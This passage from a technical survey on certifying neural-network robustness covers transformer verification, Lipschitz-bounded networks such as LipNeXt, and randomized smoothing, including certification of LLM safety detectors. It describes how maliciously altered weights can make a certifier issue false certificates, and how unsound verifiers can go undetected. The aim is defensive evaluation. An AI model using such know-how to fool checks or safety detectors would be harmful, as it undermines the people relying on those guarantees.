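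Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Shi's method uses the lower plane −x − y − 1. The plane x + y − 1 is equally valid, and so is any mixture of the two:

xy ≥ α(x + y) − 1, for any α between −1 and 1

Now suppose the margin is 1.2 + xy. Its true minimum is 0.2, at x = 1 and y = −1. The lower bound is −1.8 with α = −1 or α = 1, which is too low to prove robustness. With α = 0, the bound is 0.2, so the network is provably robust.

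Huang and colleagues tested their method on networks with one to three attention layers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They changed the numbers that represent one word of each review and looked for the largest radius they could certify. The adjustable planes gave a larger radius than the fixed ones in more than 85% of cases, but the gains were modest. For the three-layer network trained on Yelp reviews, the average ℓ2 radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142. Checking one radius on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes, and large language models have dozens of such layers.

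*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) deals with the other difficult part. Its method assumes that each score can vary independently within known limits and that the values are fixed. Raising a score increases the weighted average only if the value at that position is above the current average. At the maximum, positions with high values therefore have their highest possible scores and all others have their lowest. A program can find the exact maximum by sorting the values and trying each cut-off between high and low. On small attention models for handwritten digits, this certified most of the inputs that standard CROWN could not. In a full transformer, however, the scores depend on one another and the values also change, so the bound for the whole network is still inexact.

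Few researchers have worked on verifying transformers so far, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with a simpler kind. These networks classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. DINOv3-7B, the largest model in the chest X-ray comparison, is also a vision transformer and has about 90,000 times as many parameters.

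The competition's language benchmark avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the verification. A model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that receives 30 numbers per sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, but its proofs do not cover how Sentence-BERT would represent an untested sentence.

### Proving one part of a language model

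In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) rebuilt a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to make one small part of it provable. The task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it.

Somani replaced softmax with a piecewise-linear function, removed the normalization layers, and used a simpler activation function. Together, these changes raised the model's average prediction error from 3.134 to 3.206. Somani then replaced the relevant part of attention with a short program that sets the attention weights from the words and their positions alone. Fixing the prompt therefore fixes these weights, so the calculation no longer multiplies two unknown quantities.

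The proof covers a circuit with three connections inside the rebuilt model. A solver showed that the circuit chooses the right quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list. The choice also stays the same if each number just before the output layer changes by up to 0.01. The checks took 67 seconds in total. They do not cover the original model, other prompts or any output except the two quotation marks.

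The circuit for a closely related task, closing a square or curly bracket, was much harder to isolate. The extracted circuit matched the model exactly only when it kept all 144 attention heads.

### Verifying a network in pieces

Another way to reduce the computing resources needed is to divide the network and prove something about each part. Software engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The verifier chooses a set S of values that may pass from the first part to the second. It then proves that every input in the perturbation set produces a value in S, and that every value in S leads to a positive margin. Together, these two results prove that the whole network is robust. Each proof concerns a shallower network and needs less memory.

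Choosing S is difficult. Suppose the first part computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ for inputs between −1 and 1, and the second part computes the margin 3 + y₁ + y₂, whose true minimum is 1. If S is the square in which y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, the minimum over S is −1 and the proof fails. If S is the diamond |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 2, which contains exactly the values that can occur, the minimum is 1 and the proof succeeds. With thousands of neurons at the cut, a set that captures how their values depend on each other can require a great deal of computation, while a simple box ignores that dependence.

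NeuralSAT's developers have adapted assume-guarantee reasoning to neural networks, in work that Ladner and colleagues list among the tool's references. The same group has begun developing ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values intended for large GPT models.

### Bounding rules written by language models

For each nonlinear function in a network, a verifier needs a bounding rule, such as the two lines CROWN uses for ReLU. Specialists usually derive these rules by hand and prove them sound, which takes time whenever designers adopt a new function. In *SAIL*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2026) used language models for this work.

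In their system, the language model proposes a rule and a solver tries to prove it sound for every possible range of inputs. If the proof fails, the system measures how far the rule's limits miss the true values and returns this score to the model with a counterexample, and the model tries again. Where handmade rules existed, GPT-5's rules certified as many images. GPT-5 also wrote rules for functions that had none. On three-layer digit classifiers, its rule for the GELU function certified 94% of correctly classified images, but its rule for the ELU function certified only 14%.

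Many transformers use GELU, which resembles ReLU but is smooth and dips below zero for negative inputs. The solver couldn't handle GELU or ELU, so Gu and colleagues checked the rules for both by hand. In describing the GELU rule, they call the function monotonic and take its bounds over an interval from its values at the two ends. But GELU isn't monotonic, because it falls before it rises. Its values at −2 and 0 are about −0.05 and 0, but between them it drops to about −0.17. A verifier that used only the values at the ends would miss this dip and could prove false statements.

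### When a proof is wrong

Even a correct rule can lead to a wrong certificate, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic because the format cannot hold 2⁵³ + 1. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers.

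Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much floating-point rounding matters for a certifier that uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The certifier's developers had formally verified it, and it rounds nothing in its own calculations, but it assumes that the network rounds nothing either. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none when searching at the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3.

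The results changed when Murray altered the weights, as a malicious supplier could. The altered digit classifier adds one million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancels the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the scores. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

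Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the perturbation set, and certifies an image only if its margin is large enough to absorb that movement as well as the perturbation. This certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and needed only milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where additional high-precision measurements recovered most of the lost ones. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the same networks in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray's theory covers fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU, but not smooth ones such as the sigmoid, so it does not yet apply to transformers.

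Programming errors are another source of wrong answers. The main track of the 2026 competition recorded 1,135 incorrect results, but this figure also includes missing or invalid counterexamples. A tool called Agate accounted for 955 of the incorrect results, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

A tool can also give wrong answers without a penalty. When two verifiers disagree, the organizers accept the claim that a property is false only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if nobody finds one. This makes one 2026 result hard to interpret. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed every image for which an attack found an adversarial example, so a program that always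 answered "robust" could have scored just as well. ACT's proofs may be correct, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to address this problem. They built some of the tasks around counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so they know that those properties are false. SuperSimple's attack found none of these counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the 60 properties, found counterexamples to 45 and was penalized on the remaining one, its only penalty in the main track. Vibecheck also proved 14, found counterexamples to 39 and received no penalty.

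### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proofs are harder to check, because verifiers in the competition only have to report that they succeeded. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require a proof that a separate program can check.

For branch and bound, such a proof could list the splits and the calculation that settles each case. The earlier example, with margin 3.2 + y₂ − ReLU(p), would need two entries. The entry for p ≥ 0 would give a lower limit of 0.2, and the entry for p ≤ 0 would give the multiplier β = 1 and a lower limit of 2.2. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions and needs none of the complicated code that searched for the proof.

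The proof gets longer with every case, so a search that needed millions of subproblems would leave millions of entries to check. Also, a checker that uses exact fractions confirms only that the idealized network is robust. The network in use rounds its numbers, so proving that it is robust requires a separate bound on rounding errors, such as Murray's.

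## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Bound propagation starts from a finished network and calculates how much its scores can change near one image. Developers can avoid that calculation by building a network with a known limit on its sensitivity. Certifying an image then takes no more computation than classifying it. This works even for a network with two billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the largest in the 2026 verification competition.

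### From a margin to a radius

A function f has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

A pneumonia classifier might compute a single score f(x) and predict "pneumonia" when the score is positive and "no pneumonia" when it is negative. If the score's Lipschitz constant L is 2 and an X-ray scores 0.6, changing the X-ray by an ℓ2 distance r moves the score by at most 2r, so the score cannot reach zero unless r is at least 0.3. In general, the certified radius is |f(x)|/L.

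With more labels, the output is a list of scores, and L limits the ℓ2 change of the whole list. Suppose the list changes by a distance of 1. The margin shrinks most if the top score falls by 1/√2 and the runner-up rises by 1/√2, which lowers the margin by √2. An input change of r can therefore lower the margin by at most √2·L·r, which gives

radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2·L)

The developer computes L once, then runs the network once on each image to get the margin. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, present this as the currently known guarantee that requires the least computation. L holds for every possible input, so a certificate for an X-ray from hospital B is as valid as one for an X-ray from hospital A, though each certificate covers only small changes to its own X-ray.

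### Why ordinary networks fail

When one layer feeds into another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the pair. The ℓ2 constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1. If a network has twenty layers with a spectral norm of 1.5 each, the bound is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A margin of 0.8 then certifies a radius of only 0.00017. Changing a single value in the image by one brightness step, 1/255, moves the input 23 times that distance.

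The product bound can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. The product bound for the pair is 2.25, but together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.75. Ten such pairs have a bound of about 3,300 and a true constant of about 0.06. Calculating the true constant of a general network is NP-hard.

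Ordinary networks can also actually be very sensitive. Brau and colleagues moved a CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary of a standard network, ResNet-56, and the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By comparison, a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Dividing every score by 1,000 divides both L and the margin by 1,000, so the radius stays the same. Developers therefore fix L at 1 and train the network to widen its margins. One common training penalty is zero when the correct label leads by at least √2·ε and grows as the lead falls below that.

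### Layers that preserve distance

The best way to keep the product bound tight is to use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each has a spectral norm of 1, as does any product of them, so the bound is exact for the linear layers.

Merely capping the spectral norm at 1 would also be sound, but such layers may shrink differences along some directions. If twenty layers each shrink the difference between two images to 90% of its size, only 12% of it remains, and the margin shrinks accordingly.

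Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. Early methods penalized departures from orthogonality, which left the weights only approximately orthogonal. Most later methods train unrestricted parameters and convert them into an orthogonal matrix with a fixed formula, which the program has to evaluate in every layer at every training step.

LiResNet, an earlier network for certified image classification, instead estimates each block's constant by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the block's matrix. Brau and colleagues warn that such estimates approach the true value from below. Stopping too early therefore underestimates the constant and overstates the certified radius.

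### How LipNeXt works

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the matrices orthogonal by changing how training updates them. Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each matrix, which destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt's training program multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead. It first removes the part of the gradient that would pull the matrix away from orthogonality. From the rest it forms a matrix A whose entries change sign when rows and columns are swapped. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal:

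exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

In two dimensions, A contains a single angle θ, and exp(A) is a rotation by θ.

Calculating the full exponential is slow for large matrices. But large networks train in small steps, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the power series are enough. The program measures the size of A by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It stops at the A² term if the size is below 0.05, at A³ if it is below 0.25, and at A⁴ if it is below 1. Otherwise it calculates the full exponential.

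Leaving out terms introduces a small error. In two dimensions, stopping at A² multiplies the length of every vector by √(1 + θ⁴/4), where θ is the rotation angle. This is an increase of about two parts in ten million when the Frobenius norm of A is 0.05. After ten thousand updates the increase would be 0.2%, and the stretch factors of different layers multiply. The program therefore replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the training data.

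Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, a technique that steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. Their version returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the rotation accumulated since then, because a plain average of two rotations can shrink vectors. For example, averaging no rotation with a quarter turn gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. On CIFAR-10, dropping either correction lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about one percentage point.

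An image network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. Most do this with convolutional filters, but a filter that preserves distances can do very little. For example, a filter with two weights, a and b, turns a row of pixels containing a single 1 into one containing a and b, so preserving its length requires a² + b² = 1. The same filter turns a row with two neighbouring 1s, whose squared length is 2, into a, a + b, b, whose squared length is 2 + 2ab. These squared lengths are equal only if a or b is zero, so the filter can only shift the row or flip its sign.

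Hu and colleagues state this as a general theorem for filters that act on one channel at a time (a channel is one of the numbers the network stores at each position). If the image wraps around at its edges and the filter is small compared with the image, the filter preserves all distances only when it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The size condition is necessary because, on a row of four pixels whose ends join, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves every distance.

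LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels instead of using convolutions. In each block, one sixteenth of the channels move one position up, and equal shares move down, left and right. The other three quarters stay in place. Without any shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

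A complete block computes

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b)

Here X is the block's input and p is a learned pattern that marks positions. The orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels so that the shift S does not always move the same ones, and Rᵀ undoes the mixing. M is a second orthogonal matrix, b is a list of constants and σ is the activation function.

The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This never increases the distance between two inputs, and it often preserves more of that distance than a ReLU would. For example, a ReLU turns both −1 and −3 into zero, whereas their absolute values are still 2 apart.

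After the last block, LipNeXt reduces each channel to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. Averaging would also be sound, but it can shrink differences much more. For example, a channel with the value 1 at all 256 positions is at distance 16 from a channel of zeros. Averaging reduces that distance to 1, while LipNeXt's pooling keeps it at 16. No step in the network can increase a distance, so L is at most 1 and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

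### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for ℓ2 radii of 1 and 36/255 (about 0.14) and compared them with earlier Lipschitz networks, including BRONet, which builds its convolutions from orthogonal matrices:

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy (radius 1) | Certified (radius 1) | Accuracy (36/255) | Certified (36/255) |
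|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | – | – | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Large networks can now be certified if developers design them for certification. Training them is also practical. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt can use fast 16-bit arithmetic, while BRONet relies on Fourier transforms that need more precision.

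To see how much size helps, Hu and colleagues trained networks of different widths, each with 32 blocks, on 400 of the ImageNet categories. The radius was 1:

| Channels | Parameters (approximate) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
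| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 percentage points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 64 blocks added 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing.

These gains are steady but small. On the full benchmark, doubling the number of parameters from one to two billion raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points. Even at 2 points per doubling, raising it from 22.4% to 50% would take about 14 more doublings, or 16,000 times as many parameters.

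Training on more data may allow a smaller network to reach similar certified accuracy. With generated images added to its training set, BRONet came within half a percentage point of the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with one twenty-third of the parameters. Hu and colleagues did not use generated images on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they found that enlarging LipNeXt further without extra data lowered its certified accuracy. With generated images, a version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255.

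### What the guarantee costs

The largest LipNeXt trained for radius 1 correctly classifies 41% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. *LipsFormer* (2023) reports 83.5% accuracy for a network with only 24 million parameters, designed for stable training rather than certification.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not make such losses inevitable. Suppose any two images with different labels are at least 2ε apart. An X-ray x can then be scored by subtracting its distance to the nearest pneumonia image from its distance to the nearest healthy image and halving the result. Moving x by r changes each distance by at most r, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It also classifies every known image correctly with a radius of at least ε. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that some networks limited in this way can approximate any single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The difficulty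 therefore seems to be learning a function that also works on new images.

The certified changes are also small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly over them, alters each by 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step. Turning a single black pixel white alters three values by 1 each, an ℓ2 change of about 1.73, which is already outside a ball of radius 1. A new scanner would usually change an image far more than that.

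The method cannot certify existing models either, because their weight matrices are not orthogonal and making them orthogonal would change what the models compute. A hospital that wanted this kind of certificate would need a classifier designed and trained for it from the start.

### The problem with attention

Transformers are a further obstacle because standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* by looking at a position whose input is zero. That position's relevance scores are all zero, so it gives every position equal weight. If the other inputs are large, a tiny change to the zero input can shift nearly all the weight to one position.

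For example, suppose three positions have the inputs 0, 10 and −10, and each number is its own query, key and value. The output at the first position is the average, 0. Changing the first input from 0 to 0.1 raises that output to about 5.8, which is 58 times the change in input. If the other two inputs are 100 and −100 instead, changing the first from 0 to 0.01 raises the output to about 57.5, or 5,750 times the change. This ratio grows without limit as the other two inputs move further from 0.

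Limiting the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but it can still be large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) showed that it grows with the square root of the number of positions until sequences become quite long. One reason is that many positions can attend to the same one. If 100 positions all copy the first, changing the first by 1 changes 100 outputs by 1 each, which is an ℓ2 distance of 10.

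Kim and colleagues proposed computing attention scores from the distance between query and key instead of their dot product. If queries and keys share weights, this form of attention has a global bound on its sensitivity, but the bound grows with sequence length. *CertViT* (2023) applied this kind of attention to pretrained vision transformers and notes that simply forcing the Lipschitz constant down leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), transformers rebuilt from Lipschitz parts did no better than LiResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

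In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how much performance a language model loses when its Lipschitz constant is bounded. Transformers normally add each layer's output to its input, which can double the constant at every layer even if the layer itself has a constant of 1. The researchers replaced this sum with a weighted average, rescaled the attention scores, removed the normalization layers and capped the norm of every weight matrix during training.

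With a Lipschitz bound of 10, their 145-million-parameter model predicted the next token (a word or part of one) correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the caps until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. Dividing a margin by that number gives a radius too small to be useful. The model's true sensitivity is probably far lower, since its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, but a certificate has to rely on a proven bound.

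To tighten the bound near a particular input, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a local bound that depends on how the attention weights are spread. Softmax reacts little when one position has almost all the weight, and most when two positions share it equally. Yudin and colleagues also proposed a training penalty that lowers the bound. To certify robustness, a local bound would have to hold throughout the perturbation set, not just at the original image.

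Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, redesigned attention to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 when only the position doing the attending changes. Altering an image usually changes the other positions too, and for those changes they prove only that some finite constant exists. They also acknowledge that the step size their layer needs is hard to determine in practice.

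In *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, Pethick (2026) limits the total attention each position gives to 1, and does the same for the total it receives. This prevents many positions from all copying the same one, and the resulting bound on sensitivity does not depend on sequence length. Pethick uses the bound to study and improve training, not to certify predictions.

The strongest certified results so far come from networks without attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaced attention in a vision transformer with channel shifts, and LipNeXt also relies on shifts. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

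## Certifying by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify classifiers of any design, including transformers, because it only requires running them. The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can alter the result.

### From votes to a radius

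Let f be an ordinary image classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every value in the image. These numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label, A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g also returns A for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

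R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and slightly more cautious formula is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the vote. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies of x as A, and an attacker moves x by a distance of 1 to x′. The noisy copies of x′ form the same cloud shifted by 1. The move does the most damage if the 1% of points that f doesn't label A are rare in the first cloud but common in the second. These are the points furthest along the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and answers A only on the side containing x.

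The boundary must be 2.33σ, or 1.16, from x for 1% of the first cloud to lie beyond it. The centre of the second cloud is only 1 from x, so about 63% of that cloud is on the near side and A keeps its majority. A loses its majority only when the move is longer than 1.16. Every other classifier with the same vote keeps its majority for A over at least that distance, so the radius holds for them too. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same vote and changes its label beyond R.

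This argument does not depend on the network's layers or size. The same radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound. For any f, the score Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, and dividing the score by 1/σ gives the radius. Smoothing therefore limits sensitivity without constraining the weights.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. It first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, to pick the candidate label A. Then it classifies a fresh batch of 10,000 or 100,000 and computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A, usually at 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the program uses it in the formula; otherwise it abstains. Reusing the first batch would overstate p_A, since the program picked A for being the most common label in that batch.

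If the network classifies 99% of 100,000 noisy copies as A, the lower bound is about 98.9%, and with σ = 0.5 the radius shrinks only from 1.16 to just under 1.15. With the same percentage of 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.99.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for 100,000 copies. Φ⁻¹ of that number is about 3.8, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. The limit is 1.6 for 10,000 copies and 2.2 for a million, so ten times as much computation raises the limit by only about 0.3.

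The certificate covers g, not f, so a hospital would also have to use the vote for its everyday predictions. Predicting takes fewer noisy copies than certifying. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph but abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still make the program abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie.

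### What the noise costs

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, using a network called ResNet-50 that is small by current standards.

The noise also lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was right on 67% of photographs and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3 required σ = 1, and accuracy fell to 44%, with a certified accuracy of 12% at that radius. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. Ordinary networks do badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues had to train their network on them.

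ℓ∞ guarantees are especially weak for large images. Changing each of d values by ε moves an image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For this photograph, the maximum radius of 1.9 becomes about 0.005, little more than one brightness step. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, as certified training does on CIFAR-10, would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12. With 100,000 copies, that would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

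Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so an image with 16 times as many pixels may tolerate four times the σ and have four times the certified ℓ2 radius. But the ℓ∞ radius stays the same, because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √d, and √d is also four times as large.

### Removing the noise first

Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing in 2020. A second network, the denoiser, cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier. The theorem still applies because it holds for any f, including the two networks combined. Developers can therefore use a classifier trained without noise.

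*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, which they learn to do at many noise levels. The method finds the level that matches σ, rescales the noisy image to fit that level and runs the model once to estimate the clean image. Image generators normally repeat this step hundreds of times. A single step was faster and led to more accurate classification, perhaps because each further step adds new noise and destroys information about the original.

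Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, without retraining either. On ImageNet, accuracy was 77.1%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 was 54.3%, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method they list. At radius 3, where the noise is much stronger, certified accuracy was 13.1%, lower than the 23.4% an earlier method had reached.

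The denoiser creates a small distribution shift. Its output is the original image plus σ times the error in its estimate of the noise, so the classifier receives images slightly unlike those it was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to handle this shift. For each training image, they adjusted the noise to increase the classifier's error, denoised the result and trained the classifier on it. On ImageNet, this gave 64% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 79% accuracy, compared with 59% and 76% when they trained on ordinary denoised images. They tested only 100 photographs, so the gain in certified accuracy amounts to five photographs.

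Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, do without a separate denoiser. They train one network to represent an image in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then teach it to classify noisy images directly. On ImageNet, this beat the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' method by 5.3% on average, with about 1/85 of the computation. Some multi-step denoisers need far more computation still. Lei and colleagues found that one of them, DensePure, took 52 minutes for a single photograph. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the guarantee to denoising in many steps that adapt to the image along the way.

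### Compared with LipNeXt

Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet photographs at radius 1 than the largest LipNeXt does:

| Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noisy copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 57% | 37% | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 10,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 79% | 64% | 10,000 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | none |

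LipNeXt needs one run per image, and its certificates do not depend on chance. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing may wrongly certify an image with a probability of up to 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. When the vote is unanimous, lowering this risk to one in a million takes only twice as many noisy copies for the same radius. They also object to the amount of computation, which has kept most smoothing experiments to 1,000 test images or fewer. Minutes of computing per image might be acceptable in a hospital that reads a few hundred X-rays a day, but would be too slow for a car's camera.

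### Deleting and replacing words

Text has no pixel values to add noise to, so smoothing for text deletes, masks or replaces tokens at random. The certified radius is then measured in the number of tokens changed.

Suppose each noisy copy of a 100-word text shows 10 random words and masks the rest. If an attacker replaces five words, the mask hides all five in about 58% of the copies. Those copies are the same as they would be without the attack, so the attack can change at most 42% of the votes. With two possible labels, a label with more than 92% of the votes therefore keeps its majority, but the classifier has to reach that share while seeing only 10 words in each copy.

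*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fills the masked positions with synonyms so that a language model receives natural sentences. It then groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest group. Its bound multiplies the 42% by a stability factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the same label would need only 71% of the votes, so a γ set too low would give false certificates. A synonym also depends on the word it replaces, so a changed word can still affect copies in which it does not appear. To save computation, a language model first removes the less important words. The certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but changing a word in the full text could also change which words remain.

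Masking and replacing words keep the length of a text fixed, but an attacker can also insert or delete words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers replacements, insertions and deletions, using only random deletion as noise. Random deletion can turn both "not a good film" and "a good film" into "good film", and the proof relies on such shared remnants. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of longer texts, which can usually spare more words. It uses 5,000 noisy copies per text.

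In one comparison, the median number of texts that a certificate covered was 30 orders of magnitude larger than with earlier methods. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that increase would correspond to only about five more substitutions, because each additional substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly one million to ten million.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies safety detectors, which are language models that classify prompts as harmful or not, using the same worst-case argument as for images. Each possible noisy text has one probability if it comes from the original prompt and another if it comes from the altered one. The worst detector answers "harmful" on the texts with the lowest ratio of the second probability to the first, including just enough of them for their first probabilities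 to add up to the observed share of "harmful" votes. Finding these texts is a fractional knapsack problem, which a program can solve by sorting the texts by this ratio.

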